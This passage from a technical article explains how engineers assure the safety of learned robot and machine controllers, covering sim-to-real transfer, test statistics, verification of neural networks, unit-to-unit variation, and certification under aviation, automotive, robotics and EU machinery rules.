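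Domain randomisation varies the simulator during training and is meant to make a policy tolerate such errors. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) describes a four-legged robot that learned to walk in 4,096 simultaneous simulations, which varied the friction at its feet between 0.4 and 1.1, varied its body mass and applied random pushes. If the real robot's properties and surroundings are within the ranges used in training, they resemble conditions the policy was trained on.

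This works only if the simulator can represent the error. No choice of mass and friction can reproduce a motor's delayed response if the equations contain no delay. The walking policy transferred poorly until the developers added a small network that imitated the real motors. He and Xu (2026) report in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* that an earlier four-legged robot also needed a better motor model before its policy transferred well. Varying the wrong quantity may achieve nothing. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), for example, reports that randomising the motors' control gains brought no clear benefit on the real bicycle.

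### Results on real robots

Varying position and viewpoint during training seems to improve real-world performance more than varying appearance. In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026), varying the camera position and the table height raised real-world success rates more than varying the background or the lighting. *AffordSim* (2026) trained policies only in simulation, then tested them on picking up a real banana and putting it on a plate. The policy π0.5 succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts when training had varied the object's position, the background and the lighting, and in 1 of 10 when the position had stayed fixed.

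With so few attempts, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven. But three other policies showed the same pattern, which strengthens the evidence. Together, the four succeeded in 12 of 40 attempts with varied positions and 2 of 40 without.

The survey by He and Xu shows how much the gap depends on the task. Policies trained on simulated images rebuilt from real scenes succeeded in 86% of attempts, compared with 97.5% for policies trained on real data. In an experiment with cloth, a policy trained in simulation succeeded in about 90% of attempts at the easiest task but only 40% of attempts at folding diagonally, because simulators poorly represent how fabric stretches and folds.

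Most such figures are less certain than they look. In each of 185 papers, He and Xu examined one central claim. Only 15 of the papers combined a properly controlled comparison with a measure of how much the results varied, and He and Xu found no independent replication. In *SRL-MPC* (2026), a new navigation method succeeded 25 percentage points more often than the old one in 20 paired trials with real robots, but chance alone would produce a difference that large one time in eight.

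Real trials also vary in ways that simulations don't. *CLIFT* (2026) notes that nobody can reset a real scene exactly, and that small changes in lighting, object position or hardware wear can make a task much harder. The study therefore used the same fixed layouts for every policy and ran 100 trials per task in each round of training.

### How many hours without a failure

A machine that fails with probability p in each trial gets through n independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e⁻ᵖⁿ. This falls to 5% when pn is 3. After n trials without a failure, engineers can therefore be 95% confident that

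p < 3/n

One hundred successes in a row show only that the failure rate is below 3%. Testing the helicopter weight estimator required only about 1,800 samples because its requirement concerned an average error. Testing whether a system meets a limit on rare failures requires far more samples.

The same rule applies to hours of operation. Showing that a machine fails dangerously less than 10⁻⁷ times an hour takes 3 × 10⁷ hours without such a failure, or about 3,400 machine-years. A fleet of 1,000 robots running day and night would need almost three and a half years. A single failure in that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 × 10⁷ hours.

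All those hours have to come from an unchanged configuration. If the manufacturer retrains the policy every month, 1,000 robots collect about 730,000 hours per version. If no failures occur, those hours show only that the failure rate is below 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, a bound forty times too high. The hours also have to be independent and representative. A thousand robots driving the same aisles collect hours quickly but may meet few new situations.

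One GPU running 4,096 simulated robots at normal speed can collect 3 × 10⁷ hours in ten months, and 20 GPUs can do it in about two weeks. But the result bounds only the failures the simulator can produce. With the gripper pads described above, an object could slip out of a real robot's hand in cases where the simulated robot would never drop it.

For a rate this low, engineers therefore need to combine tests with other evidence. They can prove that the control rule is safe if the brakes reach a certain force, then test whether the brakes reach that force, which is much easier than waiting for collisions.

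### Machine tools, wafer stages and accelerators

Precision machines built from the same drawings still have different errors, so technicians measure them on each machine and store the corrections in its controller. Part of the software therefore differs from machine to machine.

Heat is a major source of error in machine tools. Steel grows by about 12 micrometres per metre for each degree Celsius. If a one-metre screw that positions a cutting tool warms by 5 degrees, it grows by 60 micrometres, roughly the width of a human hair. The controller can compensate by predicting the expansion and shifting the target position. A network that predicts the screw's average temperature to within half a degree leaves an error of up to 6 micrometres from this cause.

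*Data-Driven Temperature Modelling of Machine Tools by Neural Networks* (2025) compares neural networks for predicting machine tool temperatures. It also cites work that used randomised heat simulations to improve the forecasts for a three-axis machine. Robot developers use the same method to deal with friction. The simulations can vary the room temperature and the cooling, but they can't show where a technician glued the sensors on a particular machine.

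Limiting the correction makes the network easier to trust. If the controller never shifts the target by more than 80 micrometres, a wrong prediction can spoil a part but can't drive the tool into the table. To check accuracy, the machine can touch a reference ball of known position between cuts and compare the result with the prediction. This tests the machine at its current temperature, which a factory test can't do.

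A wafer stage, which carries silicon wafers through the machine that prints chips, has to follow its path to within nanometres. Much of its accuracy comes from feedforward, a force calculated in advance from the planned motion, like the term F in the elbow's control law. Suppose a 20 kg stage accelerates at 30 m/s², which takes 600 newtons, and its feedback loop resists errors with a stiffness of 10 newtons per micrometre. A feedforward error of 0.1%, or 0.6 newtons, then moves the stage 60 nanometres off its path. To stay within 1 nanometre, the stage needs a feedforward force accurate to about 0.002%.

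A linear formula can't capture all the friction and bending at this level, so researchers add networks that learn the remainder. *Physics-guided gated recurrent units for inversion-based feedforward control* (2025) combines linear feedforward with a recurrent network that is simpler than the helicopter estimator's LSTM. The experiments used two masses joined by a spring and a damper. This rig bends like a flexible machine, but success on it doesn't establish nanometre accuracy on a wafer stage.

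Learned feedforward has an advantage for verification because it depends on the planned motion and not on the measured position. A limited error in it may make the stage miss its path, but it can't make a stable linear control loop unstable, and the feedback still pulls the stage back toward the path. If a network replaces the feedback, an error in the network can make the loop unstable.

If engineers train the network on each stage, however, the weights differ from stage to stage, and a proof about one set doesn't cover another. They can verify each network separately or prove a property that holds for all permitted weights, as the helicopter team did by limiting the size of the weights.

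Particle accelerators are an extreme case because only one unit may exist. *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* (Fink, Adiego and colleagues) reviews networks for steering beams, aligning crystals in the Large Hadron Collider, reading radiation monitors and controlling a cooling tower. It gives no achieved accuracies, so it is more useful for learning how to check such controllers than for judging how well they work.

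For the cooling tower, CERN researchers used a verifier to check whether the network could ever command certain fan speeds. They gave it the claim that no input leads to those speeds, and it found a counterexample, which proved that the speeds were reachable. This checks only the network. Verifying the temperature over time also requires a model of the tower, and Fink and colleagues found that no single method handles large networks, feedback and all the properties of interest. Searching for failures scales best but can't prove safety. Model checking could examine the final code, including errors introduced when engineers convert the network, but in Fink and colleagues' experience it can't handle large networks.

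### From one unit to the next

Robot arms of the same model also vary between units, and learned policies can be very sensitive to these differences. In *SPACE*, Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on one Franka Research 3 arm to lift a box onto a desk, then ran the policy on a second Franka Research 3. One arm dated from 2022 and the other from 2024, and both used the same controller settings. The success rate fell from 98% on the first arm to 18% on the second.

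Replaying a recorded sequence of commands showed why. The average error in repeating the motion was 6.3 millimetres on the original arm and 32.6 millimetres on the second arm. The policy had learned which commands to send, and the same commands moved the second arm differently.

Lee and colleagues had the policy predict the desired movement of the hand instead, and let a small linear formula convert this into commands for each arm:

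command = W × movement + b

If an arm moves only 8 millimetres when told to move 10, W has to be about 1.25. The robot finds W and b by making ten short random motions, which takes about a minute. With this calibration, the policy succeeded in 84% of attempts on the second arm.

The formula keeps adjusting while the robot works, so it also helps with changes after delivery. When the box weighed 530 grams instead of 90, the original policy never succeeded, while the calibrated one succeeded in 92% of attempts. But the experimenters reset W and b before every attempt, so the results don't show what happens if the formula adjusts for weeks, for example if it compensates for a slowly failing gearbox and so hides the symptoms.

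Training on many units is another remedy. *Learning from Fleet Experience* trained policies on data from up to 96 robots and tested them on two robots that had supplied none. In 120 attempts per task, split between the two robots, success rates on five tasks ranged from 93.3 to 99.2%. It seems likely that the larger number of training units explains part of the contrast with Lee and colleagues' 18%, but the comparison doesn't prove it, because the robots, tasks and training methods also differed.

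For a claim about the whole fleet, the number of robots tested matters as well as the number of attempts. Suppose some units are unsuitable for a policy and a test always identifies them. If two randomly chosen units pass, up to 78% of all units could still be unsuitable, with 95% confidence, and more attempts on the same two robots wouldn't lower that figure. To show with the same confidence that fewer than 5% are unsuitable, 59 randomly chosen units would all have to pass. When that many units aren't available, a quick check of every unit before delivery is usually better.

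Such a check has to test the assumptions behind the earlier evidence. For the positioning stage, a technician can measure the braking at full load and compare it with the value used in the proof. The technician can repeat the measurement every few months to detect drift, and use the rate of drift to decide when the next check is due. If a part is replaced during a repair, the old measurements don't apply to the new part.

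### Keeping evidence when the hardware changes

How much evidence survives a change depends on which assumptions the change affects.

| Change | Evidence that usually still holds | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|---|
| Another unit of the same design | Proofs, code analysis and timing bounds | Calibration and acceptance tests |
| Replacement motor of the same type | Proofs, code analysis and timing bounds | Torque, friction and braking measurements |
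| Different type of motor | Code analysis, and proofs whose limits the new motor meets | Plant model, hardware-in-the-loop and full-machine tests |
| New processor | Proofs about the control rule, measurements of the mechanism | Compiled output, execution times, hardware-in-the-loop tests |
| New camera | Proofs that don't depend on images | Perception tests and the policy's success rate |
| Retrained network of the same size | Proofs about the envelope, analysis of the code | Proofs and tests of the network's behaviour |

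A proof with a list of its conditions is the easiest evidence to keep when hardware changes. The proof of the stopping-distance rule, for example, still holds for a new processor that finishes every cycle within T. But engineers who replace a camera have to measure a large policy's success rate again, because nobody knows which properties of the old camera the policy relied on.

When a machine's processor is replaced, failure-free hours in the field are the hardest kind of evidence to reuse. Ten million hours with the old processor provide little evidence about timing errors on the new one, although they remain good evidence about the gearbox. Whether an authority must approve the changed machine again is a separate legal question.

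Engineers can feed sensor data recorded in the field to the new computer and compare its commands with the recorded ones. This takes little effort and catches many conversion errors, but the recorded scene doesn't react to the new commands, and the test doesn't include the motors. In one experiment, Lee and colleagues changed only the arm's controller gains, raising them by half. The commands in a replay would have been identical, but on the real arm the original policy's success rate fell from 98% to zero because the hand overshot the box every time.

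## What standards, regulators and certificates require

A certificate applies to one named configuration of hardware and software, used for a stated purpose within stated limits. Lee and colleagues' box-lifting policy stopped working on their first arm when they raised the controller gains by 50%, and a certificate for the original setup would not have covered the new gains. Anyone who changes the configuration has to find out which evidence the authority will require again. For learned components, several of the documents that should specify this are still drafts.

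### What a certificate covers

In aviation, a type certificate approves a design, including its computers and the versions of their software. Each aircraft built to that design then gets its own certificate of airworthiness. Authorities approve software only as part of an aircraft, an engine or a piece of equipment, so a company can't have a flight control program certified and then sell it for use in any aircraft.

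Using a certified part doesn't certify the whole machine. The certificate for Sonair's ADAR sensor doesn't cover the brakes of the robot that carries it, or whether the robot's builder has made the detection zone long enough.

Settings are part of the configuration too. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, includes rules for setting safety parameters in software and verifying them with checksums and identifiers. If someone raises an arm's speed limit from 0.25 to 1 metre per second, the checksum no longer matches the one on record. This reveals the change, but an engineer still has to decide whether the new limit is safe. Similarly, a checksum on a neural network's weights can reveal that the weights have changed, but not whether the network is safe.

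Standards are voluntary unless a law or a contract requires them. In the European Union, if a product meets a harmonised standard, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. For most machines, the manufacturer assesses compliance itself and signs a declaration, and no outside body issues a certificate.

### How conventional standards divide the work

IEC 61508, the general safety standard, covers hardware and software in separate parts. Its failure rates cover only random hardware faults, so for software it prescribes development methods that become stricter as the integrity level rises. ISO 13849-1 sets similar requirements for machinery, using performance levels.

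In aviation, DO-178C covers software and DO-254 covers electronic hardware, mainly custom circuits such as those on an FPGA. For an off-the-shelf processor, engineers rely largely on the manufacturer's data, the processor's service record and tests of their own software running on it. The amount of work depends on how much harm a failure could do. DO-178C sets 71 objectives for level A software (whose failure could destroy the aircraft), 62 for level C and 26 for level D. Valot and colleagues assumed level C for their helicopter weight estimator.

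Many of these objectives concern traceability. For the positioning stage, links run from the requirement "never hit the end stop" to the stopping-distance rule, then to a formula, and then to particular lines of C and their tests. Engineers follow the links forwards to check that every requirement has been implemented and tested, and backwards to find code that no requirement calls for, which they have to justify or remove.

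A neural network passes this traceability check, but an assessor could follow every link and learn nothing about how the machine will behave. The loop that multiplies and adds traces to a requirement to compute weighted sums, but the individual weights don't trace to any requirement. Structural coverage has the same limitation. IEC 61508 offers little help. Its 2010 edition mentions artificial intelligence as a technique for correcting faults and recommends against it from SIL 2 upwards.

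### Aviation and the W-shaped process

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. They work down the left side from requirements to code, then up the right side from tests of single functions to tests of the whole system. *CoDANN II*, a 2021 report by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the company Daedalean, describes a W-shaped version for learned components, which in effect puts two Vs side by side.

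In the first V, developers start with the requirements for the learned component, then collect and check the data, plan the training, train the model and verify the result. This stage produced the accuracy figures for the helicopter estimator. In the second V, they turn the trained model into a program for the aircraft's computer, verify the program and integrate it into the system. Valot and colleagues' bit-for-bit comparison belongs here, just after the model leaves the training computer. The process also calls for an independent check of the data and the training.

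Connecting the W to DO-178C is harder than the diagram suggests because, as Valot and colleagues write, it is unclear how the requirements for a learned component relate to the high-level requirements that DO-178C starts with. They propose treating the two as identical. The limit on the average error then becomes an ordinary software requirement that engineers test on the finished program, and most of the remaining work is conventional.

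EASA set out its expectations in a concept paper. The second issue covers machine learning that assists people (Level 1) or works with them (Level 2). In June 2026, the agency opened a proposed third issue for ten weeks of comment. According to EASA, the proposal adds reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules. It also covers Level 3, advanced automation, which a person may supervise remotely or not at all.

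A concept paper only indicates what an authority will probably want. The formal rules are at an earlier stage. In November 2025, EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, partly to carry the requirements of the EU's AI Act into aviation rules. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), comments closed in March 2026, and the agency still had to respond to them in September. A second proposal is to apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

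Industry is writing its own standard, which EUROCAE will publish in Europe as ED-324 and SAE International in the United States as ARP6983. The two organisations have had a joint committee since 2019. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists the document as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026, and the committee meets again on 7 December.

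The first edition will not cover every kind of machine learning. The committee plans an analysis of reinforcement learning for June 2027, so developers of controllers trained that way will have to wait longer for guidance. Valot and colleagues note that the draft also excludes unsupervised learning, in which a model finds patterns in data without being given correct answers. Their system uses such a model to recognise flights unlike those in the training data, so no standard covers one of the parts meant to protect the estimator. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a US research report from June 2026, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

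Guidance on multicore processors is more developed. EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration both publish it under the number 20-193. It applies when more than one core is active and at least one program is at level A, B or C. Applicants must identify every interference channel, such as a shared memory or bus, and then show that each program finishes on time in the final configuration with all the others running. If they can show that the processor keeps the programs sufficiently separate, they may verify each program's timing separately. The margin that Aït-Aïssa and colleagues added to their four-core time bounds would need much more support to meet this guidance, because they would have to show which channels it covers.

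### Cars and general-purpose standards

Carmakers follow ISO 26262 for faults in a vehicle's electronics and software. ISO 21448 covers shortcomings that aren't faults in that sense, as when a camera system works as designed but overlooks a pedestrian in low sun. ISO (2024) added ISO/PAS 8800 for AI systems in December 2024, to be used with the other two.

*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) shows how they fit together, using a network that estimates how much charge a battery has left. Engineers first derive safety requirements for the vehicle function, as ISO 26262 prescribes, then assign some of them to the AI system. If training can't make the network meet its requirements, the engineers have to change the surrounding design so that hardware meets them instead. They might, for example, add a simple voltage check that warns the driver before the battery runs flat.

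For other industries, ISO/IEC (2024) published TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI that sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for the first class, the second needs additional methods, and no known methods are sufficient for the third. The helicopter estimator would probably belong to the second class, and a large robot policy used as a safety function to the third. A technical report contains no requirements, so nobody can certify a product against it.

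Its successor, TS 22440, is meant to supply them. According to DIN, the German standards body, Part 1 covers three uses of AI. The first is AI inside a safety function, such as the network that looks for people around NVIDIA's forklift. The second is a conventional safety function that protects people from a machine run by AI, such as the laser scanner on a warehouse robot. The third is AI that helps to develop a safety function, as GPT-5 did when it wrote proofs for KeYmaera X. It makes sense to separate these uses because they need very different evidence. The specification isn't finished. The ISO/IEC project record lists Part 3, which contains worked examples, as a committee draft whose comment period ended on 11 April 2026.

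### Robots

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 brings the requirements for safety functions together in one chapter and ties them to the current editions of ISO 13849-1 and IEC 62061, which uses integrity levels. The required level now depends partly on the robot's class, with lighter requirements for small, slow and weak arms. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* also lists new rules for communication inside a robot, which require designers to protect safety messages against corruption and delay. This matters when messages between a safety controller and a drive travel on the same network as a policy's camera images.

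This approach suits robots with learned policies reasonably well, because the manufacturer can retrain the policy without changing the conventional safety functions. But it protects people only from the hazards that those functions measure.

The committee draft of ISO 25785-1, a planned standard for robots that have to balance, covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it would not apply to a humanoid in a home or a shop. The draft also leaves out robots whose speed and direction a person controls entirely, for example by remote control. The same humanoid would therefore be covered when a policy steers it but not when a remote operator does, although a fall would be just as dangerous in both cases. A separate Part 2 will deal with integrating the robots into a workplace. The draft was still with the committee in June 2026, and the three-year schedule that Novanta describes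 would put publication around mid-2028.

### European machinery law

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027, replacing a 2006 directive, according to a Northern Ireland Assembly note on the regulation's latest amendment. It requires an outside body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", even if the manufacturer has followed every relevant standard. The same requirement applies to such systems when they are built into a machine.

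The regulation also limits what learning may change. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, including while the machine is learning. A self-evolving machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at any time. Manufacturers must make it possible to keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload.

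IBF Solutions reports that industry representatives asked to postpone the requirements for that log and for protecting machines against corruption until 11 December 2027, because a supporting standard was late. The amendment the EU adopted in July 2026 does not include this postponement.

The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". A person detector that keeps learning in the factory clearly qualifies, but it is less clear whether one that its manufacturer trains once and then freezes does. The answer decides whether an outside body has to examine the detector. It also affects whether the detector is high-risk under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which counts a safety component as high-risk only if the product's own rules require an outside assessment.

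Machinery was originally due to meet both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation in full. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved machinery to a list of products to which only a few articles of the AI Act apply directly. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the Act's rules on risk management, training data, human oversight, accuracy, quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. For about 18 months from January 2027, manufacturers will therefore work under the Machinery Regulation's own rules on learning, while most of the detailed requirements will not yet apply. Until standards for AI in machinery exist, manufacturers may rely on those written for the AI Act.

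The amendment also narrowed the AI Act's definition of a safety component. A component now counts if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software that only optimises performance or automates a task does not perform a safety function. A network that plans a warehouse robot's route could still count if its failure would endanger people or property, but arguably not if an independent scanner would stop the robot in time on any route. The network that mutes a forklift's scanner would count, because nothing else would stop the forklift if the network missed a worker.

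### A new processor or new weights

Engineers can move a deployed network's weights to a new processor or load new weights onto the existing one, and the two changes look equally small. The table compares them for the helicopter estimator and for a mobile robot's person detector that is part of a safety function. The comparison applies only if the network's structure and number formats stay the same.

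| Product | Evidence | New processor, same weights | Same processor, new weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helicopter weight estimator | Still valid | Training data, accuracy of the trained network | Reviews and tests of the code, execution time |
| | To renew | Match with the trained network, execution time, interference | Accuracy, stability, match with the trained network |
| Robot's person detector | Still valid | Detection tests, if the outputs match | Hardware failure rates, self-tests, reaction time |
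| | To renew | Hardware failure rates, self-tests, reaction time | Detection tests |

Moving software to a faster processor can require extra analysis. Valot and colleagues ran tests on two processors, the TMS570 and the T1042. The TMS570 has two cores that run in lockstep, so they behave as one for timing purposes. The T1042 has three times the clock rate but four separate cores. If the helicopter uses more than one of them, engineers moving the estimator to the T1042 have to analyse interference between cores, which could not occur on the TMS570.

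A change in the robot's reaction time changes the size of its safety zone. If the robot drives at 2 metres per second and a person approaches at 1.6, an extra tenth of a second means the robot has to detect them 36 centimetres farther away. In a narrow aisle, that could rule out the new processor even though its network gives identical answers.

The two regimes also differ on who must approve the change. EASA classifies changes to a certified design as minor or major, and major changes need more scrutiny. If a failure would be serious enough, its guidance treats a deep change to level C code as major, such as re-engineering it for a new processor. At levels A and B, any change to the executable code is major unless it only varies a parameter within an already verified range.

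That exception makes sense for something like a temperature threshold, but it would be dangerous for a network. Valot and colleagues limited the size of the estimator's network weights and showed that no weights within the limit make the calculation overflow. This verifies the permitted range only for overflow. For example, setting every network weight to zero is within the limit, but the estimator would then report the same aircraft weight for every takeoff. An authority that accepts new network weights as mere parameters must therefore require new accuracy tests each time, as Valot and colleagues do.

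Under the Machinery Regulation, a manufacturer whose product has a type-examination certificate must tell the body that issued it about any change that may affect compliance. Either change to the person detector would qualify. For robots already in use, another rule covers substantial modifications, which are physical or digital changes that the manufacturer did not plan, that create a new hazard or increase a risk, and that require new protective measures. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's legal duties, so a warehouse that retrains the detector on its own pictures could legally become the robot's manufacturer. The original manufacturer can foresee updates and plan for them in its first assessment.

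### Fixed rules or a reviewed argument

Most of these documents give engineers specific instructions, such as how to trace requirements or which failure rates to achieve. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020 for self-driving vehicles, instead requires a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a product is acceptably safe for a given use. The standard lists topics that the argument must address and requires an independent assessment, but leaves the choice of methods largely to the developer.

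For the positioning stage, the top claim might be that the stage never hits its end stop. It would rest on five others: the control envelope is safe, the network stays inside it, the program finishes within the cycle time, the brakes reach the assumed force, and the encoder reads correctly. Each has its own evidence, from a proof in KeYmaera X to a brake test on the finished machine. This structure also shows which claims need rechecking after a change. If the processor is replaced, the timing claim and the part of the network claim that depends on rounding need new evidence, but the brake test is still valid.

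A safety case is useful because it can cover technology that has no written rules yet. A developer can meet every objective of DO-178C with a neural network that makes poor estimates, but can't honestly argue that the result is safe. A safety case also has to connect evidence that falls under separate standards. This matters because the Ariane 5 and 737 MAX accidents both began with an assumption that linked one part of the machine to another.

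Fixed rules have practical advantages, though. Two assessors who check the same list are likely to reach the same result, and a small company knows in advance what it has to deliver. It is also hard for a manufacturer to avoid a rule by arguing that its product is already safe. The manufacturer of the Therac-25 could cite a tiny failure probability, but a rule requiring an independent interlock would have protected the patients anyway.

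Safety cases can fail in this way. In September 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recently completed safety case. In an official review published in 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. The people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the document as paperwork to confirm this.

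In practice the two approaches overlap, since ISO 26262 requires a safety case as well as many specific activities. Engineers know which measures work for brakes, memory and interlocks, so there is little reason to let a manufacturer argue for less. They have no such list of measures yet for the learned component, so assessors have to judge an argument that it is safe. Assessors need enough knowledge of machine learning to find the argument's weak points and enough independence to reject it.
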